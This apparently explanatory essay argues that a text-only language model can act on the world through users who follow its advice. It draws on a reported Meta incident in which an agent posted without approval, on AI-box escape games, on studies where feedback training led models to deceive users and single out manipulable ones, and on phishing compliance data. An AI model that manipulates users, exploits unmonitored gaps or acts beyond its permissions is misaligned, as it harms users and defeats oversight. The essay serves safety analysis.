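# The human user as an unmonitored actuator for a language model's goals

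## What it means for a user to act for a model

The human user of a language model can serve as its actuator, the part of a system that turns a signal into an effect in the world. In a heating system, the actuator is the motor that opens a valve when the thermostat sends a current. A language model produces only text, but a person who reads the text may do what it recommends. Security researchers and psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence, mostly for other purposes, on how often people do what a message asks, which people do, and what makes them more or less likely to.

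Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant why a colleague can't open a shared folder. The assistant replies that only a few people have access and that the simplest fix is to switch the folder to "anyone in the company", and it tells her which menu to use. She follows the steps. Her colleague can now open the folder, but so can four thousand other people, and it contains a salary spreadsheet that someone left there two years ago. The assistant had no access to the settings, so the employee made the change for it, using her own account and authority.

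Something close to this happened at Meta in 2026. According to The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question then took the recommended action. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data that they had no permission to see, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer who acted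 on it would have avoided the problem by doing other checks.

### Text, compliance and persuasion

A text-only model is a language model whose only output is text for a person to read. An agent also has tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The office assistant was text-only. Meta's assistant was an agent, though the only tool that mattered was one for posting on a forum.

The literature doesn't use terms in quite this way. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, uses "language agent" for a system that can output only natural-language text, so most of its language agents are text-only models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserves "AI agent" for systems that can make plans to achieve goals. Kenton and colleagues concede that the boundary of their category is fuzzy, because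 someone can always connect a text output to a machine. A person can also stand in for the machine. *Predictive Minds* (2023) lists ways a model without physical actuators still affects the world, including through users who ask for a plan and then carry it out, text that ends up on web pages, and text that feeds other software.

Compliance means doing what a message asks, whatever the person believes about it. The employee complied when she changed the setting, and it would still have been compliance if she had thought the advice was probably wrong. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, so it also covers a reader who changes her mind and then does nothing. If an experiment finds that a message shifted people several points on an attitude scale, that is persuasion, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of them would have changed a setting.

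*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classes persuasion as a form of influence, alongside coercion and exploitation. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses nearly the same scheme, with deception as the kind of manipulation that induces false beliefs. Kenton and colleagues add a condition to distinguish manipulation from mere error: the person's response must benefit the system, for instance by raising its score on its training objective. They do not require any intent.

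El-Sayed and colleagues admit that these distinctions are hard to apply to real text. The assistant in the office gave a true reason for the change but left out the risk to everything else in the folder. Kenton and colleagues would count an omission as deception if the system gained by it and as a mistake otherwise, but the reader can't tell which it is from the text, which is the same in both cases.

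Security professionals have older terms for related things. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into actions that harm security. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who pose as a new employee, a repair person or a researcher, sometimes with credentials to match. A pretext is an invented situation of this sort that makes a request look legitimate. Phishing is a deceptive message that asks the recipient to click, log in, pay or disclose something. The glossary entry *phishing* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists eight definitions, and all of them involve deception. If the office request had come as an email from a supposed IT technician with a link to "confirm" the new setting, it would have been phishing, and the technician would have been the pretext. An assistant usually needs no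 pretext to get the user to consider its request, since the user came to it with a question.

### What "unmonitored" means

"Unmonitored" applies to the period from the moment the text reaches a person to the moment something changes. Developers can monitor the conversation itself quite closely. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can log every word and run classifiers over it, but it usually can't see whether the user did anything afterwards, on which device, or with whose permissions.

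Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the team had about as good a view of users' conversations as anyone has. Even so, they could mostly measure only the potential for distortion, because users' actions are often missing from the transcripts and privacy restrictions limited the team to one transcript at a time. Their evidence that someone had really acted came from remarks in the conversation itself, such as a user's regret over a message already sent, so they could not detect users who acted on advice and never came back to mention it.

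Logged conversations may also go unread. El-Sayed and colleagues point to the lack of human review for the vast number of conversations that people have with these systems. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no log at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this concern about cyberattackers, who can move their use of such models offline, beyond any oversight. An ordinary user can do the same by running a model on a home computer.

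The employer's audit log will record the permission change, the employee's name and the time, but not where the idea came from. To trace the change back to the model, someone needs both the audit log and the log of the model's conversation, and has to think of comparing them. Meta ran the agent, the forum and the data systems, which is probably why reporters could reconstruct so much of that incident. If an employee puts the same question to a chatbot on her own phone, no single organisation has both logs.

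If the assistant had used a tool to change the setting itself, it would have needed credentials. Software could have blocked the tool call or held it for approval, and the call would have appeared in the audit log under the assistant's name.

### Who acts

Users, third parties and paid workers have different reasons to comply with a model's request, so a compliance rate from one group is weak evidence about another. A user chose the assistant, asked it something, and has probably had useful answers from it before. A third party receives a message from a model that somebody else is running. A paid worker does a task for money and may not know or care much what it is for.

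The Meta employee falls somewhere between user and third party. Someone else was operating the agent, but the employee had asked the question and, according to Clayton, knew that a bot had answered.

Paid workers have recently become much easier for software to reach. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 tasks that were public on 20 February 2026 at RentAHuman, a marketplace that had opened that month so that AI agents could hire people. The median price was $25 per worker. Posters had submitted 99 of the tasks (32.7%) through software instead of the website, but that doesn't prove an AI was behind them, since a person can do the same. Workers couldn't tell either, because the site labeled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 submitted through software. They also saw a description of the task without the objective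 behind it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects, while the chain of instructions spreads responsibility among everyone in it.

A text-only model can't post a job or email a stranger, because both require a tool. It can reach only its user directly, but it can reach other people when the user passes its text along. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

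### Whose aim the action serves

The same advice about the same folder can serve different aims. If the employee wants the folder open and the assistant helps her open it, the aim is hers, even if the result is bad. If a criminal uses a model to write an email that persuades her to open it, or hides an instruction in a document that the assistant reads, the aim is the criminal's. If nobody asked for wider access, but training has left the model with a tendency to recommend whatever lets it read more files later, the aim is the model's.

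The subject here is the model's own aims, but most of the data come from attackers. Criminals have sent phishing emails for decades, employers pay to find out who falls for them, and a researcher can imitate a criminal with a harmless message. A model that pursues an aim nobody gave it is much harder to find or to identify with confidence. In the marketplace they studied, for example, Mehta and Deshkumar had direct evidence of human operators posting abusive tasks, including bulk account creation, but only suggestive signs of agents pursuing ends that their owners had not approved. One such sign was an account called "Cursor Agent" that posted subtasks, and they couldn't rule out that a person was behind it.

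Some cases do not fit neatly into this scheme. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that one can trace an AI system's intention to its designers, the product, the user or its foreseeable effects. If a company deliberately trains an assistant to keep people talking, the aim is the company's rather than the user's or the model's, and it affects the user much as an attacker's aim would. Tampering is also hard to classify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have shown that AI systems can learn to pursue simple hidden objectives, though the feasibility of planting them in practice remains unproven. Because the attacker takes no part in the conversation, detecting a planted aim poses much the same problem as detecting one that arose by accident. Plain error serves no aim, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the advice at Meta was anything more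 than wrong.

### What a model's goal is

A model's goal here means a tendency to choose outputs that bring about some result. The term implies nothing about consciousness, or about wanting things as people do. Kenton and colleagues similarly borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as pursuing an objective if doing so predicts its behaviour well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates a formal version with a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if we can predict its movements by assuming they are optimised for reaching it. Goal-directedness is lowest when the mouse moves at random and highest when it makes only uniquely optimal moves. The paper objects that this leaves open what counts as wanting cheese, and whether a creature can want it without being aware of it. Those objections seem reasonable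 against a theory of wanting, but they matter less for predicting which advice a model will give.

Distinguishing a goal from a habit matters more. An assistant that always recommends "anyone in the company" may be repeating the most common advice in its training text. To test this, one could rearrange the settings so that a different choice would give the assistant more access, and see whether the advice changes too. If it does, a goal is the better explanation. Jones and Bergen name three possible origins for behaviour that looks persuasive: examples in the training text, direct reward in later training, and instructions in the prompt. If the behaviour comes from an instruction in the prompt, the goal usually belongs to the user or attacker who wrote it.

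There is some reason to expect AI systems to have goals that involve influencing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that the rewards of AI systems often depend on what humans do, so a system that can easily influence humans will often have an incentive to do so. An incentive may not lead to a goal, because training may never find the behaviour that would be rewarded. Intent also requires more than an incentive. Under the definition that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes, a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judged the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems to be limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret.

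### The kinds of evidence

No body of evidence follows the whole chain from a model's goal to a changed setting. The largest body of evidence on any part of it comes from simulated phishing, in which an organisation or research team sends people harmless phishing messages and counts how many do the unsafe thing. NIST's *Phishing* research programme studies staff during these exercises because they take place in real working conditions. Such studies measure how often people actually comply with an impostor's requests, but those rates may not carry over to requests from an assistant. Experiments that vary one feature of the message, such as its apparent authority or urgency, can show what causes people to comply, and trials of training can show how much it reduces compliance.

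In other experiments, a language model does the persuading. For example, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used live conversations to compare models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade, and it distinguished truthful from deceptive persuasion. Such experiments can show what a model can get people to do when researchers supply the aim, but not how often it would try without being told to.

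Usage records cover very large numbers of people who chose the assistant and brought their own problems to it, but they mostly don't show what those people then did. Case reports often include the action and the damage, and sometimes the person's own explanation, but they lack a denominator because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended with the user doing nothing.

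## The argument that limiting a model to text does not confine it

Well before chatbots became common, researchers worried about very capable AI considered building a system that would act on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first suggesting the name "oracle" for such a system. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined ways of using and controlling one. As Kenton and colleagues summarise the proposal, the oracle would be at least as intelligent as a human and would run on a single physical machine. Its operators could reset it, and it could read background information but not alter it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous.

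Some of that danger comes from the operators. Armstrong (2013) warned that people would remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might become dependent on the oracle's answers. He still considered oracles strictly safer than general AIs, because an operator can add further precautions.

### The AI-box game

When people proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware with only a text link to its programmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, usually replied that it would talk them into letting it out. Some answered that they could just say no, so in 2002 he proposed a test. He would play the AI in a private chat, and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

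He wrote down the full rules after the first two games. They mostly favour the gatekeeper, who can argue, refuse to argue or drop out of character, as long as the conversation continues until the time is up. The AI player may lie but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. A few rules help the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both then treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper must also decide without consulting friends or a committee. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more.

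Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, the first against Nathan Russell for $10 and the second against David McFadzean for $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports playing three more games at higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two before giving up, having been released in three of the five games overall.

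Others have since tried the AI box experiment. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports losing as the AI in January 2013, then beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic later that year, before losing twice more in September. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes beating a gatekeeper who had put the chance of losing at 0%, and published the logs. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper who was also certain of winning but gave in to a housemate after about four hours.

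All this is weak evidence about what a machine could do, and Yudkowsky calls it "strictly anecdotal". Most of the transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI player found an argument that would move a real operator or one that works only inside the game. For example, a gatekeeper might give in because a reported release would make the public take AI risk more seriously, and pinkgothic notes that some readers suspect this. The reason for the secrecy was that readers who saw the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them, but it leaves them with little more than the players' word. One person who read the SoundLogic log confirmed that the game had followed the rules. Even the log that pinkgothic published has a gap, which the two players filled from memory.

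The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. SoundLogic agreed to play partly out of curiosity about what arguments could persuade someone. Gatekeepers who win easily have little to write about, and several commenters under the housemate's account mention easy wins that they had apparently never written up. Tuxedage described wins for the AI player as a "statistical anomaly". Nobody knows how many games people have played, so the published ones can't be used to calculate a success rate.

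The stakes were also far lower than in a real release. The gatekeepers of 2002 lost only $10 or $20 by giving in, and although later challengers offered sums such as $5,000, no gatekeeper could release a real AI. Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, as one would expect if people resist harder when more money is at stake, but five games are far too few to establish this. SoundLogic, on reflection, no longer stood by the decision and compared it to going through a phase, but this change of mind would have been little help if the AI had been real.

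A more basic difference from ordinary use is that the gatekeeper in the game knows the other party is trying to get out, has one momentous act to refuse, and gives up nothing by refusing. The employee with the shared folder had no warning, had come for help, and thought the change was routine. A gatekeeper holding out for two hours is therefore weak evidence about whether the employee would follow the assistant's instructions.

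### From oracles to language models

Kenton and colleagues asked the question about systems that already existed rather than an imagined oracle. The language agents they considered need not match human intelligence or be limited to answering questions. They disputed the view that a system which only talks or recommends could do relatively little harm, though they accepted that a text-only system is arguably safer than one that can take physical action. Because of that view, earlier safety research had mostly worried about systems that act directly, such as a cleaning robot.

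They single out two forms of manipulation. In one, the model persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet, as in the box scenario. In the other, which they call feedback tampering, the model influences the people who rate it to give it higher ratings. Ordinary training on people's ratings could produce feedback tampering, which requires neither an escape plan nor superhuman intelligence.

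*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, argues that persuasion suits machine learning because the interactions are short and feedback is plentiful. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. A company could also build a persuasive system by accident, if it trained on naive customer feedback and the model learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. The post describes a hypothetical assistant so reliable on matters its user can check that the user comes to trust it on matters they can't. It gives a 30% chance, which it calls "very made-up", that such an assistant will be possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods.

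### The argument in four premises

Applied to a text-only model with an ordinary user, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The model favours some outcome outside the chat.
2. Users act on its text.
3. It can choose text that makes the wanted act more likely.
4. Nobody who would object sees the act.

If all four premises are true, the outcome the model favours becomes more likely and nobody steps in, even though the model has produced only text. Any one premise could be false even if the others are true. A user who follows bad advice from a model that favours no outcome may do just as much damage, but that damage is accidental and will not make any one outcome consistently more likely.

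### How training on approval can reward influence

The first premise is the least obvious, because a model that predicts text has no evident stake in anyone's folder settings. Training on user approval is one way it could acquire something like a stake.

Suppose the company behind the office assistant collects its conversations and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then trains it to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones. The assistant's replies vary somewhat by chance. One tells the employee to open the folder to everyone in the company. This works at once, and she clicks thumbs-up. Another tells her to find the folder's owner and have the colleague added by name. This takes until the afternoon, and she doesn't rate the reply. She doesn't know about the salary spreadsheet, so she can't take it into account when she rates the quick fix. The next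 version of the assistant recommends that fix a little more often and mentions its risks a little less, and the company collects ratings on that version too.

No one in this story wanted folders opened, but the training rewarded text that gets them opened. More generally, a rating depends on the reply and on the user's state when rating it, which the reply itself affects. Training can therefore raise ratings by making the help better or by changing what the user believes, feels or does before rating it, and the two can't be told apart from the rating alone.

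Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

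Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, where its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim the booking had gone through or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

The advice conversations come closest to the first premise. In them, the simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, decided after hearing the model's advice, and then gave a rating that depended partly on how it went. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action much more often. So training had rewarded an act outside the chat. But the simulation assumed that the harmful action felt good in the short term, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic for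 users in general.

They answered part of that worry with a second experiment on the therapy conversations, in which only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these "gameable" users were 2% of all users, the model learned to identify them from background details and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

A model can win more approval by treating gameable users differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a sound reply pleases 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of gameable ones, while an encouraging reply pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone the sound reply earns approval 78.8% of the time, and giving everyone the encouraging reply earns it 21.4% of the time. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the reply it prefers earns approval 80.2% of the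 time, so training favours doing this. Yet the company's average satisfaction score rises by only 1.4 points, which the company could easily mistake for a normal improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model went from lying about successful bookings to subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking, which are probably harder to catch.

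The experiment used a model that is now far behind the frontier, although the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A more serious limit is that all the users were simulated. Simulated users can have quirks that real ones lack, and what a model learns by exploiting them may not work on real people. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. However, those evaluators were rating answers, not deciding what to do in their own lives.

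Later work has widened the question. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences, so the pressure need not come from a thumbs-up button. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of possible "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what a user wants and then appears to be serving the user's wishes, but it doesn't measure this effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work on people. It is still an open question whether real users' ratings have given any deployed assistant a lasting preference about the world.

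Companies have deliberately trained chatbots for related outcomes. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft and is explicitly designed to increase the number of turns per conversation. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. The company chose that aim, but the example shows that developers can successfully optimise a chatbot to change its users' behaviour.

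### Whether users act, and who would notice

The second premise is true for some acts. People ask assistants how to do things because they intend to do them, and the Meta employee did what the agent's post recommended. Determining how often people comply, and with what, requires the field data. The premise is weaker for acts that are costly, strange or clearly against the user's interests, so it would be a mistake to apply a compliance rate for folder settings to bank transfers.

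The third premise can be true without extraordinary persuasion. A user who asks a model which of two settings to choose will often choose the one it recommends, so the model can change the outcome just by recommending a different setting than it otherwise would have. Recent experiments find that models can also persuade people who aren't already inclined to follow their advice. Models can even persuade people by accident. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had asked to check its LaMDA model for discriminatory language. His conversations with LaMDA convinced him that it was sentient, which Google had not intended, and he went public.

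The premise that nobody who would object sees the act can hold even though the user always sees it, because the user may not object or may not understand what the act will do. The employee knew she was changing the setting, but not what the change exposed. The folder's owner or the security team might object, but they would have to notice the change in a log in time, and it looks like thousands of harmless changes. The premise fails for conspicuous acts. If a user copies a model's weights to an outside server, or pays a large invoice at a company that requires two signatures, someone will probably ask why.

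So the premises support one another best for small, routine acts, which users perform readily and colleagues overlook. The argument weakens as the act gets larger, because the user is more likely to hesitate and someone else is more likely to be watching.

### Objections

Some critics reply that words give a model only limited influence and that intelligence can't overcome this limit, just as a brilliant chess player who starts with half the pieces will lose to a mediocre one. They think a model might be as persuasive as a good salesman, or conceivably a charismatic leader, but that no sequence of words will make people do whatever they are told.

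There is decent support for the view that people are hard to manipulate. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have done badly, so we shouldn't expect simple tricks to work on people today. It adds that deliberate attempts to develop extreme forms of manipulation, such as the MKUltra programme, had little success, and that brief attempts at political persuasion tend to have small effects. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* notes that prisoners talk to guards every day and almost never talk their way out.

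This seems right as an objection to superhuman mind control, but the four-premise argument requires only that a model can influence which of several acceptable things a user does. An assistant also has more to work with than a prisoner does, because users describe their problem, supply the context, say what they have already tried, and come back the next day. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a shortage of personal attention is the main limit on persuasion today, and that an AI companion or assistant can supply a great deal of that attention.

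Strangers may not realize that a model wrote what they are reading, so it is risky to assume, as one variant of the objection does, that people will discount whatever an obvious machine tells them. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that participants in live chats judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, and far less often when it did not. An assistant's own users already know that it is a machine and still ask it questions.

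Training can make a model push in the same direction in every conversation, which answers the objection that a model without memory can't pursue a plan across sessions. The oracle's designers relied on something similar to this objection when they assumed that its operators could reset it, but a reset clears the conversation and leaves the trained tendency in place. If training has taught an assistant to favour open folders, every copy will push in that direction without remembering other conversations, just as thermostats in different houses all turn the heating on when it gets cold without communicating. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed arose in conversations of only one or two turns.

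The user also carries some information from one conversation to the next. If the employee comes back next week to ask about a second folder, she will describe the current settings, and the assistant can continue from there. Many assistants now have a memory function, so the objection applies to fewer products than it once did.

The objection still partly applies to plans whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. When Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and they found no significant increase in harm compared with short conversations. They attributed this to their training method, and better methods may produce a larger effect. For now, the evidence for a steady bias in one direction is stronger than the evidence for multi-step plans.

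The last objection is that agents with tools don't need people, since an agent that can change the setting itself has no reason to persuade an employee to do it. Companies also keep giving agents more tools. The objection is correct for many acts, and the human channel will matter less for them.

But people can do things that software usually cannot. They have a legal identity, so they can sign a contract, open a bank account or answer for a decision. They can also walk into a server room and approve actions that need authorisation. Yudkowsky's rules distinguish between the ability to release the AI and the right to do so. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but the game assumes a gatekeeper whom everyone else has authorised to decide. Organisations that use agents create gatekeepers like this whenever they require a person to confirm a risky action. AI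 developers do the same, as another commenter on the housemate's account observes, since part of the safety screening before a model's release consists of a person reading its output and deciding whether it is acceptable. The more such steps an organisation reserves for people, the more an agent with an aim of its own would gain by influencing whoever approves them.

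## Field experiments on how many people comply, and who they are

Simulated phishing provides the best counts of how often people do what a message asks. The recipients are at work, don't know that this particular email is a test, and decide for themselves what to do.

### How a simulated phishing campaign works

An employer, or a firm it hires, writes an email that imitates a common scam, such as a parcel notice or a request to confirm a password. Staff receive it among their normal mail, sometimes at random times, which makes it harder for colleagues to warn one another. Each copy can contain its own link, so the employer can see who clicked. The link opens a harmless page, which may look like a login form. If an employee types in a password, the server records that they did so, but a careful employer doesn't keep the password itself. Many employers then show embedded training, a page that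 explains the test and how to spot the next scam.

The log can record whether an employee opened the email, clicked the link, submitted credentials, or reported the email with a button in the email program. Opening is the hardest to measure because the log usually registers it only when the email program loads a tiny image from the sender's server, and many programs block such images. One employee can do several of these things, such as clicking the link and then reporting the email after having second thoughts.

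In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), a study of students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, about 59% of those who opened the phishing email clicked the link. Click rates are much lower as a share of all emails sent, because many people never open the email.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed an unusually detailed log of 17 campaigns that a large research university sent to its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. The log covers 192,840 emails to 19,341 employees, about ten each. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%. They opened 35.15% of the emails in campaigns that tracked opening, and submitted credentials in 2.99% of the cases where they could.

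Clicks outnumbered reports by more than two to one. This is less serious for the university because a single report can alert the security team to an email that went to thousands of people. But when an assistant gives advice to one employee, only that employee could report it.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails. In 4.14% of cases they went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password or enabling macros, the small programs inside an attached document. But as part of the experiment, two thirds of the participants saw a warning above each email. The third who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, close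 to the rate at the university.

The rates per email were small, but by the end of the 15 months, 32.1% of the participants had clicked at least once and 25.4% had done something dangerous.

*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén, 2019) reviewed 48 papers and found a mean compliance rate of 21%. Tests by the security company Cofense with 135 million emails had a rate of 12%. Neither figure is a good estimate for people in general. Sommestad and Karlzén attribute nearly all the variation among their results to real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the rates ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the conditions. Half of the experiments had fewer than about 250 participants, and only eight of the 48 papers clearly described a control group.

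### Why the same people click again

In the university's log, employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who hadn't. The gap was wider for reporting. Employees who had reported one email reported the next 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else.

People may click repeatedly because clicking changes them, for instance by teaching them that nothing bad happens, or because they were already more prone to click. Lasting differences between people can, on their own, produce quite a large gap in later click rates between those who clicked the first time and those who didn't. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 employees always have a 40% chance of clicking and the other 900 always have a 9% chance. On the first email, 121 people click. On the second, about 19% of those 121 click again, compared with 11% of the rest.

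Hydari and colleagues used two corrections to separate these explanations. The first accounts for each employee's record, because someone who has already clicked five times is likely to click both this time and next time, even if this click has no effect on the next. They estimated how likely each employee was to click on each email, given that employee's past clicks and reports. They then gave less weight to cases in which people did what their record predicted, and more weight to cases in which they didn't. After this reweighting, the people who clicked and the people who didn't have similar records, so a difference in what they do next is better evidence that the click affected it.

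The second correction deals with lasting differences that the record may not capture, such as skill or a job full of urgent requests. Hydari and colleagues added stand-ins for these to the statistical model, including whether the employee clicked on the first email in the log, how many test emails they received, and their department and job status. The model then estimates how much a click adds for people who are otherwise alike.

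| Correction | Estimated rise in the chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 percentage points |
| For the employee's record only | 9.8 points |
| For lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
| For both | 7.1 points |

Correcting for both leaves a larger effect than correcting for lasting differences alone because the two models account for those differences in different ways. The model behind the 1.4-point figure includes an unobserved tendency to click for each employee, which standard software can't combine with the weights. The model with both corrections has to rely on the stand-ins instead, so any lasting difference they miss will look like an effect of the click. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 points as a conservative lower bound and 7.1 as a plausible upper one.

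The paper concludes that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. These differences account for 88% of the uncorrected figure at the bottom of its range of estimates but only 39% at the top, so the conclusion depends on the true value being nearer the bottom.

Everyone who clicked was sent straight to a teaching page, so the measured effect of a click includes the effect of the page. Together they made people somewhat more likely to click next time and about 0.8 points more likely to report. The rise in clicking was about 4 points if the next email shared none of the earlier one's persuasive features and 11 points if it shared all of them. The rise nearly vanished after pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again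 than those who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty makes clicking feel safe. That is possible, but these finer estimates all come from the same model as the 7.1-point figure, so they may also be too large.

An attacker who keeps track of who clicked can expect about twice the success rate from those people, whether clicking made them more likely to comply or only showed that they already were. An assistant with a memory function could store a similar record of which of its suggestions a user has followed.

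Security teams often keep lists of "repeat clickers". Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, describe them as people who repeatedly fall for phishing and pose a disproportionate risk to their organisations. But a short record is weak evidence that someone belongs on such a list. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, 9.8% of participants clicked on two or more of the eight emails. If all employees had been equally likely to click on each email, about 7% would have done so by chance, or about 8% after accounting for only some of them seeing warnings. Some employees probably were more prone to click than others, but many of the repeat clickers may just have been unlucky.

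### Which people comply

Researchers have tried hard to identify what kind of person falls for phishing, with modest success. Of the 140 statistical tests that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, 116 concerned the recipient. Only 43 of these gave a clear result, and for most traits the tests disagreed.

The lack of a gender effect replicates fairly well. Lain and colleagues found none after accounting for people's jobs, and *Phishing in an Academic Community* found none among students. Some earlier studies did find a difference, which Lain and colleagues suggest comes from men and women doing different jobs, since most of the shop staff at the company they studied were women.

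The effect of age is less clear. In the company, employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click, and those in their fifties did worse than both those in their twenties and those over 60. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a 2024 study of ageing, describes earlier field experiments as consistently showing that vulnerability rises with age, and laboratory results as mixed. People who are still working after 60 may differ from retired people of the same age, which could explain some of the disagreement. The review *SoK* (2022) calls the relationship uncertain and argues that age matters mainly because it affects what people have had the chance to learn about phishing.

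Junior people seem to comply more. *SoK* cites several studies in which students or junior employees were more prone to phishing than senior staff, and in the Maryland study students became less susceptible as they advanced through their degrees. Susceptibility also varied with the kind of work. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, the most vulnerable group was staff who spent the day in one specialised program, such as a shop's sales system. Office workers and people who seldom used a computer did about equally well. A possible reason is that shop staff had to deal with email for work, while people who rarely used a computer could be suspicious of any message.

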